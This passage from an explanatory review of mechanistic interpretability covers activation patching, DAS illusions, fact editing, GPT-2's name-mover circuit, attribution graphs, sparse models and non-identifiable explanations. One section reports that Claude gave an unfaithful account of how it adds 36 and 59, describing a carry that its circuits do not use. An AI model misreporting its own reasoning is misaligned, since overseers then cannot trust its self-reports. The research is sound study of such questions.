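Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2. In one test sentence, Mary and John go to a shop, and the text breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". GPT-2 gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John" as the next word. They looked for information about the order of the names in an MLP that earlier work had found unimportant for this task. Patching a direction found by DAS reduced the preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent. Patching the whole MLP made the preference slightly stronger. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the MLP's output, the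 reduction was only 13.5 per cent. They also found a more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, which can't contain anything learned about names.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, objected to calling this an "interpretability illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They pointed out that the patch changed at most 4.2 per cent of GPT-2's answers, which they counted as a failure to find anything. They also applied the test of removing the ignored part to the small network's third value, which everyone agrees is responsible for the output. The patched output fell from 5 to 1.8, so the test seems to reject a correct explanation.

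That figure depends on the length of what remains after the removal. If we rescale the remainder to the length of the original direction, the output is 5 again. But the misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling, and without rescaling both directions lose much of their effect, so the test can't distinguish them in this network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial there, because rotating the coordinates swaps the two directions.

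The evidence from GPT-2 is better, especially the experiment with random weights. Wu and colleagues are right that a dormant route is a real feature of a network, and it could matter to someone studying how the model might behave in unusual states. But a dormant route doesn't help explain why the model wrote "Mary" in a normal run.

DAS can also find directions that the model uses. When Makelov and colleagues applied it to the residual stream just after the same layer, the patch changed 74.8 per cent of the answers, and removing the part of the direction that the relevant later heads ignore made little difference. The direction was also close to the one that those heads' attention was most sensitive to.

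Even this direction had a larger effect than patching the whole residual stream at that point, 140.7 per cent against 123.6. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain in *Whose Effect Is It?* that the separate effects of an activation's perpendicular parts add up, approximately, to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore exceed the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect, here of about 17 points. On film reviews, a direction that DAS had learned in a small Qwen model's activation just before the output had three times the effect of the whole activation. Most of this excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match the effect of changing the whole input instead of rewarding larger effects. An unusually large effect may therefore come from how researchers trained the direction, and isn't evidence that the direction isolates a concept especially well.

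### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Hase and colleagues found that tracing where GPT-J stores a fact barely helps predict how well an edit to that fact will work. Kevin Meng and colleagues had relied on the idea that edits should work best where tracing locates a fact when they developed ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing the weights of one MLP. Hase and colleagues tested this idea on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, already knew. At layer 6, which ROME edits by default, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

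Tracing may have predicted edit success poorly partly because average success was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation to predict. But it also predicted poorly for other editing methods and other measures of success. Its predictions improved when the editing task resembled tracing, with a noised subject and the correct answer as the target. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

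Makelov and colleagues' explanation is that a ROME edit is roughly equivalent to an intervention along one direction, so it can open a dormant route through an MLP that doesn't store the fact. A successful edit therefore doesn't show where the model stores the fact.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with truthfulness. From a model's 1,024 attention heads, they chose the 16 whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Steering these heads with a simple method made the model more truthful, while steering random heads often did nothing. When they instead used training to find the best edit for each set of heads, the random sets often did just as well. They also tested 24 single heads picked at random, and for five of them, editing that head alone matched training across the whole model. The first comparison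 apparently showed which heads suited the simple method, though it had looked like strong evidence of where the model handles truth.

Results since then depend on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the correlation between tracing effects and editing success was 0.98 in one model, LLaDA, but only 0.33 in another, Dream. Tracing can also be sensitive to the prompt's wording. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), it placed the fact of where the Eiffel Tower is at layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on the phrasing, though the paper gives only a few such examples. Some researchers still use tracing to choose which layers to edit, as in the editing method *Moir* (2026).

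Knowing what a component does seems to help more with editing a model than knowing only that the component affects the output. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) studied three models' knowledge of which sport various athletes play. The researchers distinguished the MLPs that look up the sport from later components that turn it into an answer, and edited only the lookup MLPs. On multiple-choice questions, these models gave the new answer far more often than models edited at places chosen by other methods. The researchers then retrained the edited models on half of the original facts and tested them on the other half. Up to 63 per cent of the supposedly forgotten information came back in models edited at places chosen by tracing, compared with about 20 per cent in models with lookup edits.

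This makes sense if tracing tends to pick the components that produce the answer, because changing those can hide a fact while leaving it available to other parts of the model. The advantage didn't appear in every task, though. For example, most choices of location worked about equally well when the task was to change the sport of every basketball player at once.

Nobody knows for certain where an ordinary model stores a fact, so these studies can't check a proposed location directly. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) solved this by training models so that personal details of invented people could change only certain preassigned weights. They then applied three existing methods for making the models forget some of the people. The best of these hid email addresses well, but the weights it changed matched the right ones barely better than chance (AUROC 0.515). A simple method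 given the correct locations also hid the addresses, and fewer of them came back after retraining. For numerical details such as phone numbers, however, the best existing method held up just as well under retraining.

Ordinary training doesn't confine facts to a chosen set of weights, so the advantage may be smaller in other models. Still, the experiment helps reconcile these findings. Overriding an answer only requires an edit somewhere that can affect it, but removing the underlying information depends more on finding where that information comes from.

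### From "this matters" to "this does that"

Patching shows where a difference between two prompts can affect the answer, which is useful when someone asks why the model wrote "Paris" rather than "Rome". It also narrows thousands of components to a few worth studying. The next step is to find out what those components do.

Hu and colleagues set out five principles for getting from such findings to a mechanism. Three are the distinctions from section 1: between information that is present and information the model uses, between a component's causal relevance and its causal role (the operation it performs), and between the roles of the parts and the way the parts depend on each other. Another is to treat the choice of what to study as a hypothesis, since someone who examines only attention heads may miss a pattern spread across many of them. The remaining principle is to look for what stays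 the same under other conditions and then reconsider that choice, because different heads may take over a task as a model trains or grows, while the overall procedure stays much the same.

They add that every result depends partly on how researchers measure it, as Zhang and Nanda found with patching.

Suppose ablating a head stops a model from refusing harmful requests. The head might detect harm, or it might only start the apology that opens the model's refusals. Either role would explain this result, but they lead to different predictions. If the head detects harm, ablating it should also make the model worse at saying whether a request is harmful. If it starts apologies, ablating it should not affect those judgements but should impair other apologies, such as one to a customer for a late parcel. Hu and colleagues recommend tests of this kind, in which researchers first state what a component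 does and then predict which later quantities will change and which will not.

Researchers often have to change several parts to find out how they depend on each other. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on a region in each half of the mouse brain that is active while the animal prepares a movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to normal, but when they silenced both, activity did not recover before it was time to move. Each side can therefore keep the movement plan going and restore it in the other.

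The same approach would work on head A. If ablating either head A or another head B alone lowers the score by one point, but ablating both lowers it by seven, then each head probably compensates when the other is removed. Someone who tested them only one at a time would conclude that neither matters much.

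## When does describing a circuit explain an output?

We can know that heads A and B compensate for each other without knowing what either of them does. A circuit description should fill that gap by naming the parts that produce a behaviour, giving each one a role and tracing what they pass to each other. This is roughly what the mechanists in section 2 wanted from an explanation. Researchers can be right about some of these claims and wrong about others, so each needs its own test.

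### How GPT-2 picks "Mary"

In a classic example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied the task from section 5, where GPT-2 small has to continue a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model's score for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than for the wrong one. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

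They worked backwards from the output using path patching. This replaces only what one attention head sends to a chosen destination, using the value from a sentence with three unrelated names. Once they had found the heads that directly affect the answer, they looked for the heads that affect those, and so on. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. Its main route has three steps:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John". Induction heads attend to the word after it, "went", where previous token heads have recorded which word came before. The duplicate token heads and induction heads then signal that the name is a repeat and where it first appeared.
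2. At the last word, "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") pick up this signal and pass it to the name mover heads, which then attend less to "John".
3. The name mover heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

The other two groups are more surprising. Negative name mover heads lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps to make the model less confident and so reduce its loss when it is wrong. Backup name mover heads mostly take over when the name movers are removed. When the researchers knocked out all three name movers, the score difference fell by only 5 per cent.

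Wang and colleagues tested what the heads do as well as how much they matter. To check that name movers copy names, they calculated what these heads would output if they attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five words more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. They also patched the duplicate token and induction heads with outputs from other sentences. Changing where the repeated name first appeared had at least 88 per cent of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing the names but not their positions had less than 8 per cent of that effect. So these heads seem to pass on a position in the sentence rather than the name itself.

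### Three tests of a circuit

To test the circuit as a whole, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside it with an average over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. Let $F(C)$ be the average score difference with only circuit $C$ running normally, and $F(M)$ the same for the whole model. They used three criteria:

- Faithfulness: the circuit should do about as well as the model, so $|F(M) - F(C)|$ should be small.
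- Completeness: they should stay alike when both lose the same heads. For every set $K$ of heads in the circuit, $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small.
- Minimality: every head should matter. For each head $v$, there should be some set $K$ such that removing $v$ as well makes a difference, so that $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large.

Completeness matters because a model may have two separate circuits for the same task. Either one alone would pass the faithfulness test, but describing only one would leave out part of how the model does the task.

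The circuit reached 87 per cent of the model's score difference, leaving a faithfulness gap of 0.46. Every head passed the minimality test, though some contributed only about 1 per cent. The circuit also looked complete when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original score difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation.

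The worse of two circuit descriptions can have the better faithfulness score. Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit without the negative and backup heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, although it left out heads that they had good reason to include. Removing random heads or whole groups of heads showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete.

The choice of replacement values also limits what the circuit explains. Averaging over sentences with other names removes information about which name is correct, but keeps the information that a name should come next. The researchers also left all the MLPs running, and GPT-2 can't do the task without them. The circuit therefore explains well why GPT-2 wrote "Mary" rather than "John", but explains little about why it wrote a name rather than "the".

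Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 rated the right name as more likely than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, while *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives the model's accuracy on the task as roughly 80 per cent. Presumably the lower figure also counts as failures the sentences where GPT-2 rated some third word as the most likely, and the circuit explains little about those.

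Later studies have filled in parts of this account. Makelov and colleagues' direction for the order of the names (section 5) fits the idea that position is what matters. Wang and colleagues also wondered whether backup heads occur only in this task, and the self-repair experiments that Hu and colleagues describe suggest that they don't.

### Tracing a single output

Wang and colleagues explained how GPT-2 handles a whole class of sentences. An attribution graph, like the one for Dallas in section 1, describes one output on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to make these graphs.

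They start by training a replacement for the model's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. It consists of millions of features, of which only a small number are active at a time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the features' activations and the estimated MLP output are

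$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}) \qquad\qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where the $W$s are learned weights and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Training brings $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ close to the real MLP output while keeping few features active.

The best replacement for a small 18-layer model chose the same next word as the original on only half of the test prompts, though Ameisen and colleagues had left out the words that were easiest to predict. To correct the replacement for each prompt they study, they add an error term at each point to make up the difference between the real MLP output and the estimate, and they copy the attention patterns from the original model. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, but this match isn't evidence for anything,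 since the corrections guarantee it. The researchers compare the corrected replacement to a straight line that touches a curve at one point and may be far from it elsewhere.

The strength of the arrow from an active feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of the direct paths between them. The arrows into a feature add up to its input, so the graph divides each feature's activity among its causes. Arrows also come out of the error terms, but none go in, and nobody can interpret them.

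The graph for a short prompt can have millions of arrows. Pruning removes about nine-tenths of the features and other nodes and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour the graph accounts for, but hundreds of nodes may remain. The researchers then group features by hand. In one example, the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features responded to "Digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter mattered for this prompt, so the researchers treated the three as one. Grouping features takes judgement, and no automatic method they tried worked well enough.

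The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model. The researchers test it by suppressing groups of features in that model, as in the Dallas example. In the acronym example, suppressing either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" group weakened a group labelled "say DA_", as expected.

Some of these checks are weaker than they look, because the method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on features before that layer have to agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. They also usually chose the layer that gave the largest effect.

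In a broader test, the researchers ablated single features and compared the effects with the graphs' predictions. The predicted and measured influences of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72. Changes to the replacement model and to the original also had similar effects one layer later, but the effects diverged over further layers, especially in size. So the graphs seem fairly reliable about neighbouring steps and less reliable about long chains.

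### What the graphs leave out

The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried (see Section 1). They say that even in the successful cases, they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

The biggest omission from an attribution graph is what determines where the model attends. Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. An induction head probably found the earlier "Aunt" and attended to the word after it. Similarly, when the model correctly answers "B" to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer to the letter B in the list of options, not to anything about 1945.

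The S-inhibition heads in the "Mary" circuit work by changing where the name movers attend. An attribution graph with fixed attention patterns might therefore miss the most important part of the circuit, and would probably show only that the output "Mary" came from the earlier "Mary".

Other gaps come from the transcoder. Lindsey's team gave Claude a request for malware with the letters scrambled, and Claude refused. The graph showed almost nothing but error terms at the scrambled words, so the team couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Graphs also normally leave out inactive features, but a model may invent an answer because something has switched off its "can't answer" features. The team found those features by comparing prompts about a real person with prompts about an invented one.

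Šekrst and Geld compare the replacement model to a laboratory animal that biologists study in place of another species. Even if the replacement closely imitates the original model, the two may work differently, because different mechanisms can produce the same outputs.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested a cross-layer transcoder on an artificial network whose true circuits the researchers knew. The transcoder could match the network's behaviour while replacing a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps. If this also happens in large models, the two-step route from Dallas to Austin is more believable, because the method tends to hide such chains rather than invent them. The shortcut that Lindsey and colleagues found beside it is less certain, since the transcoder might have partly created it.

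We could avoid this problem by tracing circuits through the model's own neurons, though we would still need to label them. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that we can describe a computation about as concisely with MLP neurons as with sparse autoencoder features.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two main routes. A rough route starts from features for numbers near 36 and near 60, which lead to a feature for sums near 92. An exact route uses only the last digits. A feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 leads to features for sums ending in 5. Together, the two routes give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

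When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the exact route collapsed but the rough one hardly changed, and the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the wrong last digit. This supports the claim that the routes are separate, but the graph doesn't show which wrong digit will appear. Using the 9 twice would explain the 8, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but when they suppressed the 9 instead, the model answered 91, and using the 6 twice would have given 92.

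Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers had checked that the same features were active in this conversation, and neither route carries a 1. Claude gave the answer before it wrote the explanation, so the explanation can't have helped produce the answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process.

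In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms from section 2, the self-report is plausible but unfaithful. It is partly right, since the model does combine the 6 and the 9. But if Claude carried a 1, some state should represent the carried digit, and changing that state should change the tens digit. The circuit description makes different predictions, and the experiments support those.

The same "6 and 9" feature is active in some texts that don't look like sums. One is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year comes next. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the "6 and 9" feature with one for "9 and 9", the model predicted 1998 instead. This is better evidence for the label than the original sum, because it shows that the feature has the same effect in a very different text.

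Other researchers describe addition geometrically. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, and argue that they add by rotating it. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes an addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that works on circular representations. These are different models, so the accounts may all be right. Ameisen and colleagues see most of their features as rough and exact versions of the rotation method, although some, such as those for sums beginning with 9, don't fit.

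### Models with fewer connections

Another way to avoid a replacement is to train the original model to be readable. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had just a few connections.

They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it when everything else in the model was frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

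One task was to close quoted text with the matching quotation mark. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, which determines the closing mark. The circuit includes every step, even how the head selects where to attend, so it comes closer to a full mechanism than the graph for "Sally".

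Another circuit measures how deeply nested a list is by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. From this, the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this error, and very long lists also caused it in ordinary models of similar ability.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the most capable models. They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

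To test whether the circuits carry over to ordinary models, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with learned "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's representation of the type of quotation mark and sent the change across the bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, showed a weaker effect. These are only two cases in four-layer models, and a bridged sparse model is again a substitute for the model we want to explain.

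Results from other methods are mixed. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) made GPT-2's attention sparse after its normal training, and the new circuits overlapped with the old ones by about 40 to 50 per cent. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) removed weights from trained image models and found that circuits made up at least as large a share of the remaining weights as they had of the original weights. A circuit in a sparse model is therefore not much more than a good hypothesis about an ordinary model.

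In follow-up work, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested how readable the sparse models are. They had a language model write a short description of when a single weight matters, then removed the weight everywhere except where the description applied. If the description is good, this should restore most of the performance lost by removing the weight everywhere, while removing it only where the description applies should restore little. On new text, about 15 per cent of the non-zero weights in OpenAI's model reliably passed, and 10 per cent in another sparse model, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two ordinary models. The sparse models did clearly better, but most of their weights still have no short description that passes.

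*Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a circuit that predicts a word for eating after a hungry character goes looking for something. Strongly reversing its "hunger" neuron made "eat" much less likely and verbs such as "spin" more likely. The paper also reports a "completeness" score. Unlike Wang and colleagues' criterion of the same name, this score measures how much of the behaviour survives without the circuit, so zero is ideal.

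### Circuits that pruning creates

Gao and colleagues checked that their circuits were sufficient for each task and that removing them badly damaged performance. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) repeated the work on short English stories and again found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. It then tested whether the pruning method could find a circuit for a task that makes no sense. In the ordinary task, the model should continue a phrase such as "when Rita went home," with "she", and about 10 nodes were enough. In the nonsense version, the right continuation was "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time.

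The model had never learned this rule, so the pruning must have created the circuit by choosing what to remove. A commenter on the post explained that in a large network, one can choose parts to delete whose effects cancel out to leave almost any result.

Pruning also changed what some nodes did. In one pruned circuit, a node distinguished male from female names at the end of the sentence, but in the full model its activation there didn't depend on the name. In another, the pruned model spread its attention evenly, while the full model attended strongly to the name. Some pruned circuits also failed on new inputs that the full model handled well.

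The post ablated nodes by setting them to zero, which is harsher than OpenAI's method of setting them to their average values. Its author suspects that using averages would have given more faithful circuits. The results count against the pruning method, not sparse training. But they show why a small, readable circuit can reproduce the output and still describe only the pruned network. An easy first check is to compare what each node does in the circuit with what it does in the intact model.

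### When the labels matter

Suppose someone replaced every label in an attribution graph with a number. They could still predict that suppressing feature 12 weakens feature 40 and makes the answer less likely. The graph may be entirely correct about which features affect which others, but without the labels it doesn't explain why the answer is 95 and not 98.

Predicting 1998 in the *Polymer* experiment required knowing that one feature stands for "6 and 9" and the other for "9 and 9", because the arrows and numbers alone were not enough. Predicting the effect of swapping Texas for California also depends on the features' labels. A description gives a reason for the output when its labels help to predict what a change will do and the original model responds as predicted.

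Labelling features correctly is hard even in arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues at first labelled a feature "sums ending in 5" when it was actually for "6 and 9". Both labels fit 36 + 59, so telling them apart requires a sum such as 37 + 58, which ends in 5 but doesn't add a 6 and a 9. They expect labelling to be much harder for the dozens of features related to refusal.

A circuit can also help to explain a mistake. If GPT-2 finds the right name by detecting which one is repeated, then repeating the other name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and the gift. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate fell to 0.4 per cent, so the errors weren't caused simply by adding a sentence.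 "Because both names were repeated" is therefore a good answer to why GPT-2 ranked "John" above "Mary" here. How the repetition led to the error is less clear, because the S-inhibition heads now also attended to the second "Mary", which the original analysis had not covered.

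## Can incompatible explanations fit the same model equally well?

In section 6, one more sum was enough to choose between two labels for a feature. The choice is sometimes harder, because two explanations can predict the same output for every input and still describe different ways of producing it.

### One network, two algorithms

The XOR ("exclusive or") task has two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1. The correct output is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. One way to work this out is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether A is 1 and B is 0, or B is 1 and A is 0.

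This invented network has four neurons. It adds up their values, counting "only A" and "only B" twice, and outputs 1 if the total is 2 or more:

| A | B | "At least one" | "Not both" | "Only A" | "Only B" | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher deletes "only A" and "only B". The totals become 1, 2, 2 and 1, so every output is still right. A colleague deletes "at least one" and "not both" instead and gets totals of 0, 2, 2 and 0, which also give the right outputs. Each now has a two-neuron circuit that matches the network's output on every input and stops working if it loses either neuron, but they disagree about which algorithm the network uses.

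Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would leave only one possible value for it. Similarly, an explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the tests we have chosen. If we test only whether an explanation matches the network's output and has no unnecessary parts, this network has no identifiable explanation.

### 45,543 interpretations

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) looks for every explanation of a real XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It distinguishes two strategies in interpretability. In "where-then-what", researchers find a circuit and then work out what its parts do, roughly as Wang and colleagues did with "Mary" and "John". In "what-then-where", they start with a candidate algorithm and search the network for it.

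For where-then-what, they ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 circuits got every answer right. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. A neuron can take many values, so this requires a cut-off between "0" and "1", and the choice of cut-off can change the gate. For example, a neuron that computes A + B has the value 0, 1 or 2, so it reads as "A or B" with a cut-off of 0.5 and as "A and B" with a cut-off of 1.5. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

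For what-then-where, they tested only the same two algorithms as in the invented network. Of the ways to match these algorithms to neurons, 159 passed the field's standard causal test perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

The count of 45,543 explanations exaggerates the problem, because far fewer differ in interesting ways. Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of one circuit from another XOR network, and the first two differ only in the final gate. If $p$ and $q$ are the gate's inputs, the gate computes "not $p$" in one interpretation and "$q$ and not $p$" in the other. These disagree only when $p$ and $q$ are both 0, which never happens when the circuit runs normally. Two of the four formulas that passed the causal test in that network are also the same algorithm with some 0s and 1s swapped. But two different explanations are enough to make an explanation non-identifiable,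 and "at least one but not both" does involve different intermediate steps from "only A or only B".

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for where-then-what, and from 8 to 3,700 for what-then-where. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the decrease levelled off after four gates.

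XOR has only four possible inputs, so researchers have very little to test an explanation against. Language models have vastly more inputs, but also more parts that could combine in different ways. Méloux and colleagues also trained a network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone. More realistic data doesn't seem to remove the problem, although nobody can exhaustively search a large language model to find out how severe it is there.

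### Swapping intermediate results

The causal test that both algorithms passed comes from the theory of causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger developed with Goodman, Potts and Icard, among others. In this theory, an algorithm is a simplified description of a network, and it is faithful if changing a step in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

Suppose a network receives four words and must say whether the first pair and the second pair are alike in one respect: either both pairs match or neither does. We suspect that it first works out whether each pair matches and then compares the results. The test has five steps:

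1. Choose an intermediate result in the algorithm, such as "the first pair matches", and a part of the network that might hold it.
2. Choose a base input, such as "cat, cat, dog, fox", and a source input, such as "cat, dog, fox, fox". In the base, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the right answer is "no".
3. Run the algorithm on the base, but use the source's result for the first pair. Now neither pair matches, so the algorithm's answer is "yes".
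4. Run the network on the base, but copy in the chosen part's activation from the source run. See whether the network also answers "yes".
5. Repeat this with many pairs of inputs.

The interchange-intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. If $b_i$ and $s_i$ are the base and source inputs, $v$ is the intermediate result in algorithm $A$, and $h$ is the matching part of network $N$, then

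$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[A(b_i;\, v \leftarrow v(s_i)) = N(b_i;\, h \leftarrow h(s_i))\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't.

The matching part doesn't have to be a set of neurons. As Geiger explains in *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction*, researchers can rotate an activation into new coordinates, swap some of those coordinates, and rotate it back. Distributed alignment search (section 5) learns which rotation to use.

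### Maps that can match anything

A rotation is a simple example of an alignment map, a reversible function that translates activations into new coordinates. The definition of causal abstraction also allows much more complicated maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit on these maps, any network matches any algorithm for its task perfectly, given five assumptions:

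- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinitely long. This is true of texts.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network already solves the task.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. If every input produces a different activation, a complicated enough map can identify the input from its activation. If every output can be produced by some activation, the map can also make each swap end at an activation that produces the algorithm's answer. The match then comes from what is effectively a huge lookup table inside the map.

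The proof establishes only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. On a version of the matching-pairs task with lists of numbers instead of words, rotations scored much worse at the third layer of a small network than at earlier ones. A flexible non-linear map scored nearly perfectly at every layer, so the rotation scores alone don't show where the network stores the intermediate results. The non-linear map even reached an IIA of over 80 per cent on an untrained network with random weights.

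They repeated this with Pythia language models on the "Mary" and "John" task. The algorithm determines which of two orders the names come in, then chooses the name accordingly. With a flexible map, models with random weights matched the algorithm almost perfectly. So did a partly trained model with 410 million parameters, long before it learned the task at around training step 3,000.

The flexible maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but their IIA was low when the test sentences used names missing from the map's training data. This suggests that a map had learned how to handle particular names instead of finding a general step in the model. Testing on new names is therefore a useful check, and without it, a high IIA from a flexible map is weak evidence.

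One algorithm also stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map. It copies the first of the four inputs and then does everything else in a single step. Sutter and colleagues think their map was too small to match this algorithm, so the low score may not be evidence against it.

### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis tested so many places that some were bound to look significant by chance, and it did not correct for this.

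*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from interpretability. Saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and causal methods have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The paper recommends running every method on such networks too, and counting how many of them score at least as well as the real one. If $B$ is the number of random networks and $k$ is how many of them do this, the p-value is

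$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper tried this on probes that predict whether a film review is favourable. Probes on the trained BERT model did much better than guessing at every layer, but they were not significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Presumably a random network still gives "terrible" and "wonderful" different activations, and the probe learns which activations go with favourable reviews. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, did better on the trained model than on the random copies only at the middle layers.

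A third test was about whether Pythia-160M has a map of the world. Probes that predicted the coordinates of places from their names explained about 45 per cent of the variance before the first layer, and about 38 per cent at the end of the model when its layers were randomised. The trained layers did clearly better than 38 per cent, so they contribute something to the map, but much of it was already present in the numbers the model assigns to each word.

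Beating a random network is a low bar, though. In the invented XOR network, both circuits would easily beat random ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore separates four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- Estimation error: the result depends on chance, such as which examples the researchers happened to use.
- Misspecification: no explanation of the permitted kind fits well. A single direction may be a poor description of something that the model represents as a curve.
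- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
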